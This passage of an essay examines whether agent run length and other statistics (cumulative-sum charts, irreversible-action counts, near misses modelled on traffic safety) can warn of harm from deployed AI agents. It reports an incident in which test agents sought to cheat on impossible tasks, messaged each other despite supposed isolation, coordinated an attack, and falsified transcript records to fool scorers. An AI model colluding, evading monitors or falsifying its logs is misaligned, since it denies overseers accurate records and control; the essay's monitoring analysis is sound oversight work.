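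The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. One of the models involved was an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. So the incident does connect long runs with harm, through a shared cause. A persistent agent with an impossible task will run for a long time and has an incentive to break the rules.

METR gives only indirect evidence of how long the runs were. It calls each transcript "extremely long" and notes that OpenAI removed some quantitative detail for commercial reasons. A chart shows when each agent was active, and 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. All of those runs would lie far beyond the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's interactive series. The main findings count agents and messages rather than actions per run, so readers can't tell from the report whether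 action counts would have singled out these agents.

METR's analysis also can't show that the agents involved ran longer than the others, because it includes only agents that used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. If the rest ran just as long, an alarm based on length would have flagged tens of thousands of runs to find 700.

The number of agents in contact with one another was a clearer sign of trouble than the length of any single run. Agents that reached the message board after the attack had started joined it very quickly, so a run didn't have to be long to become harmful. METR also judges that the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information, though METR couldn't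 tell how much of this coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

OpenAI's response to other incidents, which involved a new long-running model, also supports the premise. The company paused the model's internal deployment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It now argues that a safety test should "reflect the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment", and found that doing better on tests built from past incidents led to safer behaviour in production. Companies can use the tail to decide how long their tests should run, even if most harm doesn't happen in long runs. If one run in 1,000 lasts longer than 45 minutes and a company's tests all stop after ten, the tests will miss any failure that takes more than ten minutes to develop.

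Run length gives no warning of the many serious harms an agent can cause in its first minute, such as sending a payment to the wrong account or deleting the only copy of a database.

### How quickly a change would show

A provider that handles a million turns a day expects 1,000 of them to run longer than last month's 99.9th percentile. If turns are independent, the standard deviation of that daily count is about 32, so a 10% rise to 1,100 is about three standard deviations and stands out on the first day. If a few heavy users multiply the variance by ten, the standard deviation is 100, and a rise at least that large happens by chance about one day in six. With ξ = 0.8, a 10% rise in the count corresponds to an 8% rise in the percentile, from 45 minutes to a little under 49.

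A lasting rise in the average count becomes easier to detect with more days of data. The table shows how many days it takes for a 10% rise to reach three standard deviations, assuming the provider knows the normal rate exactly and chance variation on one day is unrelated to the next.

| Turns per day | Long turns expected per day | Days needed if turns are independent | Days needed if variance is ten times as large |
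|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 9 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 90 | 900 |

A large provider can therefore notice a modest change within a couple of weeks, while a customer with 10,000 turns a day would need months or years. The real delays are longer because heavy users come back every day.

An alarm has to balance delay against false alarms. If the large provider ignored clustering and set its threshold at three apparent standard deviations above normal, or 1,095 long turns, it would get a false alarm about one day in six. A threshold of three true standard deviations, or 1,300 long turns, would reduce false alarms to about one every two years, but a lasting 10% rise would take an average of 44 days to trigger it. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, would detect the rise sooner because it adds up small increases over time.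 Each day, it subtracts the normal count and half a standard deviation from that day's count, then adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. With the alarm set at a total of five standard deviations, the chart would detect the 10% rise after about ten days on average and give a false alarm about once every two and a half years. A company that ran a separate chart for each of 50 combinations of model and task would get a false alarm about every three weeks.

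Ecologists have had a similar problem with statistics meant to warn that a lake or fishery is about to collapse. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its variance and the correlation between successive measurements should rise beforehand. Both can rise for other reasons, and some collapses come without warning. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out those that had collapsed by chance. The records of these populations often contained apparent warnings, because a run of bad luck that ends in collapse looks like a trend.

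The same mistake would be easy to make with agent logs. An analyst who looks back only at products that had a serious incident may well find that runs were getting longer beforehand. To know whether longer runs give early warning, the analyst would also need to check how often runs got longer at products that had no serious incident.

How much a delay matters also depends on the kind of change. People's trust in agents shifts over months, so a delay of ten days hardly matters. The Hugging Face incident developed much faster. By METR's timeline, the first message on the main board appeared on the evening of July 8, more than 50 agents and over a thousand messages followed within a few hours, and the attack began on July 11. A seven-day average would by then still have consisted mostly of days before the first message.

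Run length is also a delayed signal, because a log of finished turns can't show a 12-hour turn until it ends. Counting runs still in progress solves this. A system that checks every minute can report a run when it passes 45 minutes, while someone can still stop it.

### What happens once people act on the number

Suppose a company worried about very long turns stops every turn at 30 minutes. The 99.9th percentile of turn length then can't exceed 30 minutes, but users with two-hour jobs will type "continue" three times or write a script that does it for them. The agents do the same work and the chart looks much safer, but the overseers know less than before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

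A gentler intervention can have the same effect. If an agent asks "Shall I go on?" every ten minutes, a one-hour run becomes six short ones, even if the user approves each time without reading anything. Some questions do return control to the user. In Anthropic's sample, 35% of Claude's stops offered a choice between approaches, while 11% asked for approval or confirmation. A company could shorten the tail with either kind of question, and run length alone wouldn't show which kind it had used. Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. A mandatory limit on run length has much the same weakness.

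Agents can also react to being measured. In the July incident, many agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached an answer. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents in its dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of transcripts contained tool calls whose recorded content was false. The falsifications it found were small tests, but METR can't rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. An action count or risk score based on such a transcript could be wrong. Start and end times are harder to falsify if a server outside the agent's reach records them.

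Acting on the tail can still be worthwhile. If a company adds better supervision and long unattended runs become rarer, the fall in the percentile is a success, but the company needs another way to confirm it. It could use a random sample of sessions that people read in full, or total agent hours per user, which don't fall when someone splits a job into pieces. Keeping at least one measure out of targets and automatic limits would help preserve its value.

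Warnings are also hard to evaluate once a company acts on them. If a company tightens permissions because the tail has risen, and no incident follows, the tighter permissions may have prevented an incident or the warning may have been false. Where the risk is low enough to leave some teams unchanged for a while, the company could learn more by tightening permissions for randomly chosen teams first.

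### Signals closer to the harm

Run length is popular partly because every product already records it. Other signals are more informative about danger, but some are too rare to track. The next table shows how many standard deviations a 10% rise in one day's count represents, for a product with a million turns or tool calls a day. The rates for irreversible actions and interruptions come from Anthropic, and the rate for near misses is invented.

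| Signal | Expected count per million | If events are independent | If variance is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns above the 99.9th percentile | 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Irreversible actions | 8,000 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Interrupted turns | 50,000 | 23 | 7.3 |
| Near misses | 20 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The number of runs above a fixed length is the easiest signal to explain, and it can include runs still in progress. The mean excess would show how far those runs go past that length on average, but it is too unstable, because one forgotten job that lasts a week would add about 100 minutes to the average of 100 long runs. The median excess would hardly change, and reporting it alongside the count takes little extra work.

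Irreversible actions are closer to harm because nobody can undo them, and they are common enough to track. But many are harmless, and a model has to classify which ones count. The count would be smaller but far more useful if it included only a few kinds that software can recognize without a model, such as payments above a set amount or deletions of data that has no backup.

Interruptions are common, but changes in their rate are hard to interpret. Of the interruptions to Claude, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, 7% came from users who had enough help to continue alone, and 5% came from users who had changed their requirements. A rise could mean that agents are making more mistakes or that people are watching more closely, and Anthropic prefers the second explanation for experienced users. The rate could also fall because agents have improved or because users are paying less attention.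 Counting only corrections would remove some of the ambiguity.

Two kinds of unapproved action should be counted separately. The first kind goes ahead without a person's approval because the user switched approvals off. Counting these actions measures an agent's latitude better than run length does. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The second kind goes beyond anything the user authorized. It is a sign of trouble in an agent of any age, and its normal rate should be close to zero. The messages between supposedly isolated agents in July were of this second kind, and the first message was evidence of a failure without any need for a statistical test.

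### Near misses and the evidence from roads

A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if one more thing had gone wrong. An agent might try to delete a live database and fail only because its account lacks permission, or a user might stop a payment seconds before it goes out. Near misses are more common than disasters and resemble them more closely than long runs do. Traffic engineers have tested whether near misses predict crashes.

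Crashes at any one junction are so rare that engineers may need years of records to tell whether the junction is dangerous. Near misses are much more common, and engineers can use video to measure how close they were. One measure is post-encroachment time, the gap between one vehicle leaving the point where two paths cross and another reaching it. A gap of zero is a collision, so an engineer can fit an extreme value distribution to the smallest gaps and extrapolate to zero to estimate the expected number of crashes without observing any.

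In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko used extremes of a harmless quantity, measured from video, to estimate how often right-angle collisions happen at junctions with traffic lights. They found a promising relationship between these estimates and historical crash records. Their simulations suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give confidence intervals comparable to those from four years of crash counts. The study is probably the best evidence that such extremes can forecast a harmful event.

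The extrapolation is still sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. Suppose a junction has one near miss a day with a gap under one second, and the amounts by which the gaps fall below one second follow a GPD with σ = 0.25 seconds. With ξ = −0.1, the model predicts about two crashes a year. With ξ = −0.2, it predicts one every eight or nine years, and with ξ = −0.25 a crash is impossible. A few weeks of video may not be enough to tell these values apart. The measure of closeness also matters. In a 2017 study of safety testing for self-driving cars, Daniel Åsljung, Jonas Nilsson and Jonas Fredriksson applied extreme value theory to recorded driving and found that their results depended strongly on the threat measure they used.

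This method works on roads because a gap of zero seconds is a crash, which gives a definite point to extend the fitted curve to. Run length has no such point. There is no run length at which an agent leaks data, and a ten-hour run isn't ten times closer to a leak than a one-hour run. For some harms, a company could build a measure that has one. For an agent that pays invoices, it could log how close each mistaken payment came to leaving the account, measured in minutes between the mistake and someone catching it. For an agent that manages files, it could log how many working backups existed each time the agent deleted something it shouldn't have.

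The road studies also had police records to check their forecasts against, and the traffic at a junction changes little over a few weeks. An agent company would need its own record of actual losses to calibrate near misses, and would have to recalibrate whenever the model, the permissions or the users changed. Where losses are frequent and small, as with mistaken refunds or broken builds, it could start keeping that record now.
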